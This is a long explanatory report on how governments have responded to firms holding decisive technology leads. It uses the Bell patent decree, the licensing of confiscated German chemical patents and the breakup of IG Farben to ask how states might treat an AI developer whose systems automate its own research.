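# How states have responded when one firm held a decisive technology lead

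## What a decisive technology lead is and what a state can do about it

A firm has a decisive technology lead when its rivals cannot catch up within the time that matters to a state, whatever the firm's market share. Governments have dealt with firms in or near that position for more than a century, in industries including telephones, computers and software. They left some alone, bought from many, policed their conduct, opened their patents to competitors, broke them up, and occasionally took them over. The subject matters again because a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and those systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. If one company pulled far ahead this way, its government would use tools that legislators and courts made for industries that changed more slowly.

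### Lead and market share

ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, drew more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Using a different way of counting, Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, had reported in June that its share was under half, though it still had over a billion monthly users. But customers can switch, and rivals keep producing models that are as good or better. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on one broad index of model capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

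The Dutch company ASML is the only one that can make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print circuitry on silicon. The best chips require these tools, and China can neither build nor obtain them, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Reuters, July 2026). Analysts at the bank UBS expect no viable Chinese alternative within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* describes a Chinese EUV prototype that has yet to make a chip. ASML also dominates the market for older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but its lead there is shorter and not plainly decisive. China plans to build five of these machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the 131 that ASML shipped in 2025, and UBS expects high-volume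 Chinese production in two to five years.

Competition law is concerned with market power rather than technology leads. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, describes a monopolist as a firm with significant and durable market power, meaning the long-term ability to raise prices or exclude competitors. US courts typically do not find monopoly power where a firm has less than 50% of sales, and they also consider whether new entrants could constrain its conduct. A monopoly is illegal only if the firm gained or kept it by improper means, such as exclusive supply agreements or predatory pricing, rather than through a better product, better management or historical accident. A firm could therefore hold a decisive technology lead with few sales and no exposure under competition law.

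Writers on AI often use a stronger term, "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) defines it as enough superiority for one actor to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. A decisive technology lead is much more limited. ASML has one but still loses sales because governments restrict where it may ship.

How long a lead must last to be decisive depends on the state and its purpose. A regulator worried about telephone prices can wait years for competitors to arrive, while a few months may matter to a defence ministry facing a new means of attack. Nobody has yet held a very long lead in released AI models. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests, for roughly a year after March 2023. Epoch AI, which runs the index, found that the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. By its figures,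 Chinese models have trailed American ones since 2023 by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers use their newest research systems in-house first. A lead could therefore open there before anyone outside saw it.

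### What a lead can rest on

The assets behind a lead differ in how easily a state can transfer them to others. Patents are the easiest, because a patent combines a published description with a legal right to exclude others, which a government can open by order and which eventually expires. A licence alone does not transfer know-how, the knowledge that people need to use a technology and that its patents do not contain. Sterling writes that ASML built its position in DUV through two decades of steady improvement in its machines' yield and throughput, displacing Nikon and Canon.

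Network effects make a product more valuable as more people use it, as with telephone systems, or as more companies write programs for it, as with Microsoft's Windows. Scarce equipment can sustain a lead even when the ideas are public, since a developer with more of the best chips can run experiments that others cannot. Data can also help a firm stay ahead when rivals cannot collect the same records, such as what millions of customers asked for and which answers they kept.

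A faster research process is harder to specify than patents, machines or data, which a firm holds on a given date and an official can list. The advantage lies in the rate at which the firm improves its technology, so if another firm receives a copy in January, the leader will have a better version by June.

### The range of responses

The table runs from the mildest response to the strongest.

| Response | How it works | What it takes from the firm |
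|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | The state waits for rivals, new entrants and expiring patents to wear the lead down. | Nothing |
| Buy from | The state becomes a customer and writes its needs into contracts. | Some choice over terms and uses, once the firm depends on the sales |
| Supervise | The state demands reports, tests or inspections and sets rules of conduct. | Secrecy and some freedom of action |
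| Force licensing | An order or settlement makes the firm let others use its patents or technology, free or at a set price (also called compulsory licensing). | The right to exclude rivals, and some income |
| Separate | The state splits the firm, or makes it sell a business, so that different owners control the parts (structural separation). | A business, and any advantage from holding the parts together |
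| Take a stake | The state acquires shares, sometimes a golden share: a small holding with special rights, such as a veto. | Part of the profits, or the last word on some decisions |
| Direct | The state decides how the firm develops or uses its technology, while the owners keep their shares. | Control over customers, releases or priorities |
| Nationalise | The state transfers the firm or its assets to its own ownership. | The whole enterprise, with or without compensation |

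Some legal terms apply to more than one of these rows. A behavioural remedy is an order that changes what a firm may or must do but leaves its ownership intact. The OECD's *National security considerations in competition enforcement* describes a 2023 case in which South Korea's competition authority let the Hanwha Group buy a naval shipbuilder on the condition that it treat customers and suppliers without discrimination and restrict internal access to sensitive information. A consent decree is a court-approved settlement in which a firm accepts duties without a final judgment against it, as the Bell System did in 1956 when it agreed to open its patents. State control means government power to decide how a firm develops or uses its technology, with or without ownership. It includes direction and nationalisation, and can come with a golden share.

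The ranking is based on how much the state takes from the owners, which is a poor guide to how far the lead shrinks. Nationalisation can transfer the lead intact to the state, whereas a free licence on the right patents may end it while the shareholders keep their company.

In practice, the steps also overlap. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, predicts that the United States will approach AI developers in stages. It would first seek visibility through reporting and model tests, then give conditional permission for some training runs and releases, and then move to operational integration, with classified work and priority access to hardware. The government would seriously consider outright nationalisation only if those stages disappointed it or a crisis intervened. The more likely outcome, on this account, resembles the defence industry,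 where private owners depend on public contracts and the government has priority in an emergency. China has less need to seize private firms because it has so many ways to steer them, from model registration to the allocation of computing power.

Governments can direct ASML's sales without owning the company. US-led export controls stop it from selling EUV machines and its best DUV machines to China, though it still expected about €9 billion of revenue from the country in 2026. Such controls protect a lead but can also shorten it. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that the controls had created a business case for Chinese lithography, because a chipmaker that fears losing foreign tools will accept a worse domestic one.

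### What the state wants

Most state responses aim to serve competition, military security, revenue or public safety, and the aim often determines which tool a state uses. *The Policy Playbook*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the general point that each policy lever suits different strategic goals, and adds that specialists tend to fixate on the levers they prefer.

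A state that wants competition can use licences, separation and rules of conduct to help other sellers enter the market. Microsoft illegally maintained its operating-system monopoly partly by bundling its own browser with Windows and making rival browsers hard to use. The FTC says the company settled by agreeing to end certain conduct. A state concerned with military security wants assured access for its own forces and none for its adversaries, so it tends to use procurement, export controls and directions to the firm. A state that wants revenue can tax the firm, take a stake in it or own it outright, but once it holds shares, it benefits if the firm keeps its lead. To protect public safety, a state can require testing, inspection and permission before use. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could place independent auditors inside AI companies, and cite the US Nuclear Regulatory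 Commission as a comparable model.

The aims can conflict over a single asset. Forced licensing creates rivals, but if the technology has military uses, it also makes those uses available to more parties. A 1940 US settlement made an exception for such uses. The Justice Department had accused Bausch & Lomb, an optics company, of dividing markets with the German firm Carl Zeiss, and the consent decree left Bausch & Lomb's rights in patents on military optical instruments unchanged. *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (O'Keefe, 2020) collects this and eleven other US cases. In several of them, the president had to choose. President Reagan sided with the Justice Department, which wanted to break up the telephone company AT&T, over Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who opposed it. But in 1984 Reagan halted an antitrust investigation of transatlantic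 airlines after protests from Britain, which owned British Airways and was trying to privatise it.

O'Keefe concludes that when economic and security considerations conflict, the economic ones have gained weight over time, and finds only one case, against the United Fruit Company in 1953, in which the government used antitrust to advance an unrelated security goal. O'Keefe acknowledges that twelve cases is a small sample, and the trend could easily be due to which cases happened to leave a record.

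Competition authorities prefer to keep security aims separate from competition aims. The OECD study leaves security concerns that can't be expressed as an effect on competition to regimes other than merger control, such as investment screening, procurement or trade policy. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, also favours separate channels, citing predictability for companies. Britain used separate channels in 2021, when the chip company Nvidia was trying to buy Arm, whose designs Nvidia's competitors license. The competition authority examined whether those competitors would lose access to the designs, and ministers opened a separate national-security intervention. Nvidia later abandoned the deal. Under this division, competition law would give a government little basis to act against a developer that got ahead purely through better research, so a worried government would probably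 have to act on security or safety grounds.

### When AI systems do the research

An automated research lead is an advantage that a developer gains in AI by having its own AI systems do much of its research. This research is mostly writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next, nearly all of it done on computers. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. The workforce grows because many copies of a system can work at once and faster than people. A developer can use each improvement almost immediately, without waiting for a new factory. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, some conclude that whoever first hands the research to AI can turn even a small head start into a lead that nobody overcomes.

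The loop alone doesn't establish that conclusion. If all the leading developers automate at about the same time, all of them speed up. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the delay stays the same, but the gap between what the two firms' systems can do widens while progress accelerates, because each six months brings more progress than the last. Whether that gap becomes decisive depends on what the leader can do with it before the rival reaches the same capabilities. The acceleration may also fade. Each advance may take more effort than the one before, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs take time. Economists summarize the first of these frictions in a number called returns to research effort, or r. Once AI does the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

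*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that a lead in AI would bring dominance. Capability may rise too smoothly for any single advance to give the leader a decisive edge over a developer just behind. A well-resourced competitor might also steal the model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model, though it would need the skill to use and improve the model. Competitors can also catch up without theft. Since January 2026, the best models with openly published weights have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. But four months is little time for a legislature or a court to act, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with the research.

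### Kinds of evidence

No government has yet had to respond to a decisive lead in automated research, so the evidence is indirect. Natural experiments compare cases that an outside event affected with similar cases that it did not, such as patents that a court order opened and comparable patents that it left alone. They come closest to measuring cause and effect, but they exist only where an event happened to create a comparison. They also measure only what can be counted, chiefly follow-on innovation (new inventions that build on an earlier one), which researchers usually count through patent citations. Case histories can show motives and bargaining that counts miss, but not what would have happened if the state had acted differently.

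Recent court decisions on Google and Meta show how judges now treat dominant technology firms, though the market effects of any order take years to appear. Government actions toward AI developers are the closest to the subject but the hardest to document. The Cairo Review notes that the full details of one 2026 dispute over a model's release remain classified or contested. Economic models can cover conditions that have never occurred, but their results depend on quantities such as r, for which Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited. Expert forecasts give a specific number, but a forecaster who begins with past frequencies must first choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and the number depends on that choice. A forecaster who starts from wartime arms makers will think nationalisation more likely than one who starts from software companies.

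Famous cases are also biased toward intervention, because people remember them for what the state did. A firm that kept a long lead while officials investigated it and took no action leaves few records and few books. O'Keefe found cases mainly by searching earlier literature for substantial discussion of them, and warns that some may be missing and that sensitive ones may have left no documents. If historians remember ten leading firms that governments broke up or seized, and have forgotten ninety that governments left alone, intervention will look certain from the remembered cases when the true rate is one in ten. A sounder count would select firms by the size of their lead before looking up what happened to them.

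## Measured effects of forced patent licensing

Two episodes in American history provide natural experiments on forced licensing. After the First World War, the United States let its own companies use thousands of German chemical patents. In 1956, a consent decree required the Bell System, AT&T's telephone group, to license its existing patents. Economists have used both episodes to estimate how much extra invention followed, who did it, and whether the original owners cut back their own research.

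### The Bell settlement

In the mid-1950s AT&T's operating companies owned or controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of local ones. They bought all their equipment from another part of the group, Western Electric, which had over 90% of the market for telecommunications equipment. The group's research arm, Bell Laboratories (Bell Labs), employed about 1% of the country's scientists and engineers, and its inventions included the transistor and the solar cell.

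The Justice Department sued AT&T in January 1949. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the department accused AT&T of monopolising telephone equipment by using exclusive contracts between Western Electric and the operating companies and by refusing to license patents. The department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing firms. AT&T would have to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties.

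The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied for the company. In 1952 it helped Bell get the case frozen because of the Korean War. After the Eisenhower administration took office, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In June 1954 AT&T offered one major concession, to license its patents. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Brownell that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The Justice Department gave up on the split, and the two sides settled in January 1956.

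AT&T kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and the operating companies, and Western Electric remained their exclusive supplier. In return, Bell had to license every patent it already held, free, to anyone who applied. The only exceptions were RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patent rights with Bell. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents but could not refuse a licence. The decree also barred Bell from any business other than telecommunications.

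Bell did not give up much income. It had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's net sales price, and its rates on new patents hardly changed. AT&T's shares gained about 11% relative to other large companies in early 1954, around the time Bell's managers met Brownell to discuss a settlement, and did not move much when the decree arrived. Investors seem to have thought that keeping the group together was worth more than the royalties Bell would lose. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" as a way to enforce antitrust law.

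### From citations to a percentage

Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. Inventors who built on Bell's patents still had to cite them after the decree made them free to license. Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so simply comparing counts from before and after the decree would be misleading. Watzinger and colleagues therefore needed to estimate how many citations Bell's patents would have received without the decree.

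The study matched each Bell patent with patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. It used only Bell patents published before the lawsuit, so Bell could not have changed what it patented in response to the case. It found matches for 4,533 of these 4,731 patents, using 70,180 comparison patents in all.

An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Suppose that a government opens 100 patents and leaves 100 similar ones alone.

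| | Citations a year before | Citations a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened patents | 21 | 13 | −8 |
| Comparison patents | 20 | 10 | −10 |

The order raised annual citations to the opened patents by an estimated 18%, even though they fell from 21 to 13. Annual citations to the comparison patents fell by ten. If the opened patents had also lost ten, they would have received 11 citations a year. They received two more than that, which is an increase of 18%. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the order.

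From 1955 to 1960, Bell's patents received 17% more citations from other companies than expected, or one extra citation a year for every 50 patents. Before 1955, comparison patents averaged 0.183 such citations a year, and Bell's averaged 0.004 fewer. The comparison average then fell by 0.064. The same fall would have left Bell's patents at 0.115 a year, but they received 0.020 more than that. The standard error of that difference is 0.006, which implies a 95% range of very roughly 7% to 28% for the increase.

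The timing supports the idea that the licences caused the rise in citations. Bell and comparison patents received similar numbers of citations from 1949 to 1954. Bell's began to receive more in 1955, a year before the decree, but Bell had already offered the licences by then, and the *New York Times* reported on the negotiations that May. Bell also seems to have expected the decree, because in the first half of 1955 it began to delay its pending patents at the patent office. Patents issued after the cut-off date could still earn royalties. The gap closed in 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. The comparison patents expired at about the same time, so Bell's no longer had an advantage.

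Watzinger and colleagues found no rise in citations to Bell's patents from four companies that already had access to them: the three that the decree excluded from free licences, and ITT, which had its own patent pool with Bell. Together these companies made 12% of all citations to Bell's patents. If Bell's fields had simply become more promising in 1955, these companies should have cited the patents more too.

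The 17% increase corresponds to 568 extra citations for the patents in the sample, or about 940 if the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents. Watzinger and colleagues value the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion in today's dollars, assuming that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the free licences.

### Who used the free patents

Most of the increase came from newcomers. Watzinger and colleagues counted an inventor or company as young and small if it had filed its first patent less than ten years before citing Bell and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Citations from this group rose by 32%. Citations from everyone else rose by about 6%, which was not statistically significant. Young and small companies, excluding individual inventors, produced half of the total increase, although they had made only 18% of the citations.

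One likely reason is that Bell had preferred deals in which each side licensed its patents to the other, and a new company had few patents to offer. The decree removed the need to bargain. The increase does not appear to have come from the several important researchers who left Bell in these years to join or start other companies. Citations from former Bell inventors and the people they worked with fell, while those from unconnected inventors rose.

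The decree was meant to help competitors in telephone equipment, but it failed to do so. About 42% of Bell's patents were most likely to be used in telephones and telegraphs, and the other 58% belonged to fields such as electronics and industrial machinery. Almost all the extra citations to Bell's patents came from patents unrelated to telecommunications, including many in measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. Young and small companies cited Bell more in these fields but not detectably more in communications.

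Watzinger and colleagues also made a broader comparison, between narrow technology categories that contained at least one opened Bell patent and related categories that contained none. Patent applications by other companies rose by about 25% in the categories with an opened patent between 1955 and 1960, and the increase continued after Bell's old patents expired. In communications, the rise was about half as large as elsewhere. This comparison is weaker evidence about the decree because the gap between the categories began to grow in 1953, before Bell had proposed the free licences. In the journal version of the study, published under the same title, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) conclude that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

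### How an integrated firm can still shut rivals out

After 1956, a company with a free licence could make telephones but had difficulty selling them. The obvious customers were still Bell's own operating companies, which bought from Western Electric. Selling directly to households was also difficult, because the operating companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. A witness told Congress that it was "rather a useless thing" to be allowed to manufacture a patented product without a market for it.

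The lack of customers also weakens the incentive to invent. Suppose a small company finds a way to make a switchboard 20% cheaper. A free licence on Bell's underlying patents may make the project worthwhile if the company can sell to many telephone companies. But if Bell owns nearly all of them, the improvement earns almost nothing even with a free licence, unless Bell chooses to buy the idea. Antitrust lawyers call this foreclosure, and it can occur wherever a leader controls something besides patents that its rivals need, such as a network or a distribution system.

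Watzinger and colleagues found no sign that the weak result in telephones came from inventors running out of useful things to do there, since Bell's own new telecommunications patents did not decline after the decree. Their explanation also fits later events. Bell kept obstructing new entrants through the 1960s, and the government sued again in 1974, in a case that ended with the division of AT&T in 1984. Still, this evidence can't show that licences and structural separation together would have worked in 1956, because no part of the telephone industry received both.

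Outside telecommunications, the decree gave newcomers Bell's technology and also guaranteed that Bell would not enter their markets. Some of the 32% increase among young and small firms could be due to that guarantee. The large companies that already had licences got the same protection and did not respond to it, which suggests that access to the patents mattered more. But these companies may already have been less afraid of Bell.

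### Bell's own research after the decree

Forced licensing could do harm if the leader stopped inventing. After 1955, Bell's new patents cited its older ones less often, by 0.006 citations per patent a year, but citations from other companies rose by much more, 0.020. Bell's total number of patents grew slightly more slowly than those of other established firms in its fields. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965. The subject of its research changed more clearly, moving toward telecommunications, the only business that the decree still allowed.

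Bell had unusual reasons to keep spending on research. Regulators set its prices to give it an approved rate of return, so it had little to gain by cutting research. It could also still charge for new patents. Watzinger and colleagues write that it would be surprising if other firms typically reacted so mildly. A company that depended on selling its inventions in competitive markets would have lost more from a similar order.

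### The transistor licences of 1952

Bell licensed its most important invention, the transistor, before the government required it to. Three Bell physicists built the first working transistor in 1947. The transistor switches and amplifies electric current, and it replaced the larger and less reliable vacuum tube. In 1952 Bell began to offer standard licences for all its transistor patents. A company paid $25,000 in advance, which counted toward later royalties. The royalty rate was 5% of the transistor's selling price in 1950, and Bell cut it to 2% in 1953.

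Historians usually attribute this generosity to the lawsuit, because Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices. Bell also had a technical motive. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, cite internal memos in which engineers hoped that other companies would improve the transistor and that Bell would benefit. The licences were voluntary, but Bell granted them while the government was trying to break it up.

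Bell also taught its licensees. In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how transistors worked and how to make them. Bell published the material in books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, took Bell's course. Sony, then a struggling young company, licensed the patents and had a successful pocket radio by 1957.

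Nagler and colleagues used the same method as the study of the decree, comparing 72 transistor patents with patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1952. Other companies' citations of the transistor patents then rose by about 135% relative to the comparison group, far more than the 17% after the decree. The estimate depends partly on which patents count as transistor patents. A 2017 paper by Watzinger and colleagues also counted patents by the inventors' collaborators and estimated an increase of 52%.

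When the decree cut the royalty to zero in 1956, there was no further rise. For this technology, being able to get a licence on standard terms seems to have mattered more than paying nothing for it. But the royalty was only 2% by then, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if a firm charged a very high price for licences.

The attendance lists help show how much know-how mattered. Companies that had sent people to a symposium in 1951 or 1952 made about seven times as many citations as the comparison suggests they otherwise would have. Companies that had not attended made about twice as many, but there were so many more of them that they still produced about two-thirds of the total increase. Teaching therefore appears to have helped a great deal, but it was apparently not essential. However, the attendees may have been the companies most eager to work on transistors, and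 Nagler and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effects of the training and the licences.

They acknowledge two other problems. First, the transistor was so unusual that no other patent is a very good match for it, so they also compared citations to the same transistor patents from different industries. Citations rose strongly outside telecommunications but hardly at all within it, where Bell still controlled the customers. Second, they cannot tell whether the licences produced inventions that would never otherwise have existed or only made them arrive sooner. Getting the same inventions sooner may be enough for a government that wants to end a lead quickly.

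### German chemical patents in American hands

In the older episode, a group of German firms held the lead. German companies received 70% of all US patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. American producers relied mostly on wood-based products and lagged in complex chemical synthesis.

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917. At first the act let American firms use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort. In November 1918, a week before the armistice, Congress extended it to allow the government to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed them on the government's behalf, granting most of the licences between 1919 and 1922. Any American company could apply, several could use the same patent, and the royalties were below market rates.

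*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) examines 128,953 US organic chemistry patents from 1875 to 1939, divided into 7,248 narrow subclasses. Of these subclasses, 336 contained at least one of the 727 German and other enemy-owned patents that American firms had licensed. The paper compares how many patents American inventors obtained in those 336 subclasses and in the rest, before and after the Act. Tariffs and better scientific training also helped American chemists in this period, but they affected both groups, so they should not explain a difference between them.

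American inventors obtained 0.151 more patents a year in each subclass with a licence, or one more every six or seven years. That was an increase of nearly 25% relative to the 1919 to 1939 average of 0.619 a year across all subclasses. Moser and Voena's overall estimate is 20%.

American firms chose which patents to license, so if they picked fields where demand was already growing, the increase might have happened anyway. Moser and Voena therefore looked at French inventors, who could not get licences under the Act, and found no effect on them in the same subclasses. They also repeated the analysis using all the patents that firms could have licensed, whether or not they did, and got a somewhat higher estimate. Firms seem to have taken licences mainly where American chemistry was weakest, which would make the simple comparison understate the effect.

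The full benefit of forced licensing appeared only after eight or nine years, and the effect was strongest for patents granted after 1931. The delay was partly because the patent office took two or three years to grant a patent. But even the largest effect on new applications began around 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences.

American chemists needed time to use confiscated German patents because they lacked know-how. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug from one of these patents. The German company BASF had left essential information out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, and American firms needed almost a decade to reproduce the process. Moser and Voena also found that licences held by the American company Du Pont had about four times as much effect on its inventions as licences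 held by other firms, which suggests that companies learned largely by making the products.

Bell's licensees responded within a year or two. The United States already had a strong electronics industry, and Bell gave American companies technical assistance along with the patents. Foreign companies could use the same patents for free but received no assistance, and Watzinger and colleagues found a smaller effect for them.

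### How the German owners responded

Drug companies often argue that forced licensing discourages research, because an inventor who expects to lose control of a patent has less reason to invest. But new competitors may also push the patent owner to invent more, so Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017) describe the effect as ambiguous in theory in *Compulsory licensing and innovation*. Their working paper, *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (2015), gives detailed evidence from Germany.

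One study sorted all 79,591 German chemical patents from applications filed between 1900 and 1930 into 212 research fields. In 101 of these fields, American firms had licensed at least one German-owned US patent. German inventors applied for an average of 10.77 patents a year in each of these fields before the end of the First World War and 16.49 afterwards. In the other 111 fields, the average rose only from 5.05 to 5.54.

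These averages alone suggest an effect of more than five patents a year. Baten and colleagues also controlled for other influences, including changes in demand or science that would have led foreign inventors to patent more in Germany. This reduced the estimate to 2.97 extra patents a year, an increase of 28% over the earlier average of 10.77. The increase is around 22% if calculated as it was for Bell, relative to the estimated number of patents German inventors would have produced after the war without licensing, about 13.5 a year.

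Some of the new patents may have been of little value, filed mainly to block competitors. German owners had to pay a rising annual fee to keep a patent in force, so Baten and colleagues repeated the analysis with only patents renewed for at least five years and found an increase of 17%. They also looked at the 50 German firms, including Bayer and BASF, whose US patents American companies had licensed. In the affected fields, these firms applied for 0.42 more patents a year than other German firms, a rise of 91% from an earlier average of 0.46.

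More German inventors also became active in the affected fields, and patenting rose most where there had been little competition. This supports the view that the threat from new rivals outweighed the loss of income. The evidence is not conclusive, because patenting may already have been growing slightly faster in these fields before 1918. But the true effect could also be larger than the estimate, because American firms mostly licensed patents in war-related fields such as dyes and explosives, where German producers' excess capacity after the war should have discouraged invention.

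The Act applied only to the owners' American patents, and they soon obtained new ones in the United States after the war. Bell could also charge for its later inventions, so neither case shows how a firm would behave if it had to share all its future inventions. Watzinger and colleagues cite a theoretical model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit in which a permanent rule of this kind has two opposite effects. It helps weaker firms catch up, which increases competition and research, but it also shortens the time a leader can profit from an invention. Bell had no business to lose outside telecommunications, so the gains measured there include only the helpful effect.

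### What patents and citations leave out

Both episodes involved forced licensing of patents, whose contents were already public. When a firm keeps its methods secret instead, others cannot use them with a licence alone, so a government would also have to order the firm to disclose or teach them.

Citations are also an indirect measure of innovation. Patent examiners add some of them, so a citation does not prove that the inventor used the earlier patent. A citation to a minor improvement counts as much as one to a major invention unless researchers weight them. Citation counts also do not measure prices, sales or whether anyone caught up with the leader. Bell's licensees, for example, produced about 17% more follow-on inventions while Bell remained about as dominant in telephones.

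The size of the effect varies between technologies, so an estimate from one industry is a poor guide to another. Watzinger and colleagues compare their result with a study that found citations rose by 50% after US courts declared patents invalid. Those patents may have been especially obstructive, since someone had thought them worth litigating. Another study, of patents on human genes, found no effect on later research.

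Most of the technology that the Bell decree opened was old. The patents in the main sample had been filed around 1940 on average, and had only about four years left when the decree took effect. The lawsuit alone had lasted seven years. The transistor licences covered much more recent work, which may be one reason so many more inventors built on it.

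## Measured effects of breaking up or restraining a dominant firm

The 1956 decree opened Bell's patents but left Bell in control of the customers, and rivals gained little in telephone equipment. Some governments have gone further, splitting a dominant firm or restricting how it treats companies that depend on it. Splits are rare. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, count the 1984 division of AT&T as the only break-up of a monopolist in a century under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolisation. Economists have measured what followed that split, the Allied break-up of the German chemical company IG Farben, and the restrictions that Microsoft accepted in 2001.

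### IG Farben

Germany's leading chemical companies, already partners in a cartel, merged in 1925 to form IG Farben, which became the largest chemical company in the world. Poege (2022) calculates in *Competition and Innovation* that IG Farben produced 5.8% of all patents by German inventors, and up to 16.5% of those in chemistry. During the Second World War it made much of Germany's synthetic fuel and rubber, used slave labour from concentration camps and built a plant near Auschwitz. One of its subsidiaries supplied the Zyklon B pesticide used to murder more than a million people.

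The Allies occupied Germany and in 1945 confiscated IG Farben's property because of the company's crimes and its importance to the war, without having to prove that it had broken any competition law. Müller's *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy* describes the American aim as political. The United States hoped to establish a democratic German state that domestic business could not control by dividing the company into many small ones. West German officials and business leaders had a different view of what their country's sovereignty required.

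The occupation zones largely determined how IG Farben was broken up. BASF's main plant was in the French zone, Bayer's in the British and Hoechst's in the American, and each Western power came to protect the company in its zone. British support for Bayer helped defeat a plan to put the synthetic-fibre plants into a single new firm. By early 1952 the three were separate companies again, alongside a dozen smaller businesses, and IG Farben's shareholders received shares in the successors.

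Poege compared 135 classes of chemical technology in German patent records from 1925 to 1961. The breakup of IG Farben reduced concentration more in classes where the company held a larger share of the patents and its future successors divided that share more evenly. Poege measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. For example, if one firm files 60% of the patents in a class and 40 others file 1% each, the index is 60² + 40 × 1² = 3,640. Splitting the leader into three firms with 20% each lowers the index by 2,400 points, to 3 × 20² + 40 × 1² = 1,240.

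IG Farben's patents named the parent company as owner, so Poege assigned them to the future successors mainly by where the inventors lived. In indigo-based dyes, where IG Farben had filed 76% of the pre-war patents, the split implied a 4,328-point drop in concentration. The average drop was almost 1,200 points in the most affected quarter of classes and 23 points in the rest.

After 1952, patenting grew much faster in the affected classes. For a drop of 200 points, Poege estimates a 77% increase in quality-weighted patents between 1948–51 and 1952–61, relative to classes that the split left unchanged. Part of this increase was recovery, because the affected classes had fallen behind the others after the war. Measured from the pre-war years, Poege's coefficients imply an increase of about 44%. The post-war dip disappears without IG Farben's own patents, and patents by unrelated firms still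 rose by about 60% from their 1948–51 level.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the exact percentages depend heavily on the formula. Poege used the logarithm of the drop in concentration, which assigns most of the effect to the first few points, so a drop of 200 points implies an increase of 77% and a drop of 1,200 points implies about 114%. The raw count of patents jumped immediately after the split while their average quality dipped for a few years, which suggests that firms also became quicker to file. But the quality-weighted count rose gradually, which is consistent with firms doing more research. Ederer (2021), in *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"*, adds that new suppliers entered the market and prices fell.

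The main doubt is that so much else happened to German industry at the same time. Bombing destroyed cities, the Allies dismantled factories, the East was cut off, and plastics, one of IG Farben's strongest fields, were growing quickly. Poege's results hold after controlling for wartime destruction, dismantling and the division of Germany, and when plastics are excluded. Because IG Farben may have invested most in fields that were going to grow anyway, Poege also ran a test using only how its patents in a technology were spread among the successors, regardless of how much it had invested there. One standard deviation less concentration on this measure still went with about 20% more patents. A rival explanation would therefore have to involve something that varied with how the company's laboratories happened to be distributed across the occupation zones.

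### The division of AT&T

In 1974 the Bell System was the largest private employer in the United States, with about a million workers, and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, still had 82% of the market for telephone equipment. The Justice Department sued that November, accusing Bell of refusing to connect rival long-distance carriers and other companies' equipment to its local networks, and of steering its local companies' purchases to Western Electric. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated Bell, had been trying for decades to encourage competition through rules of conduct.

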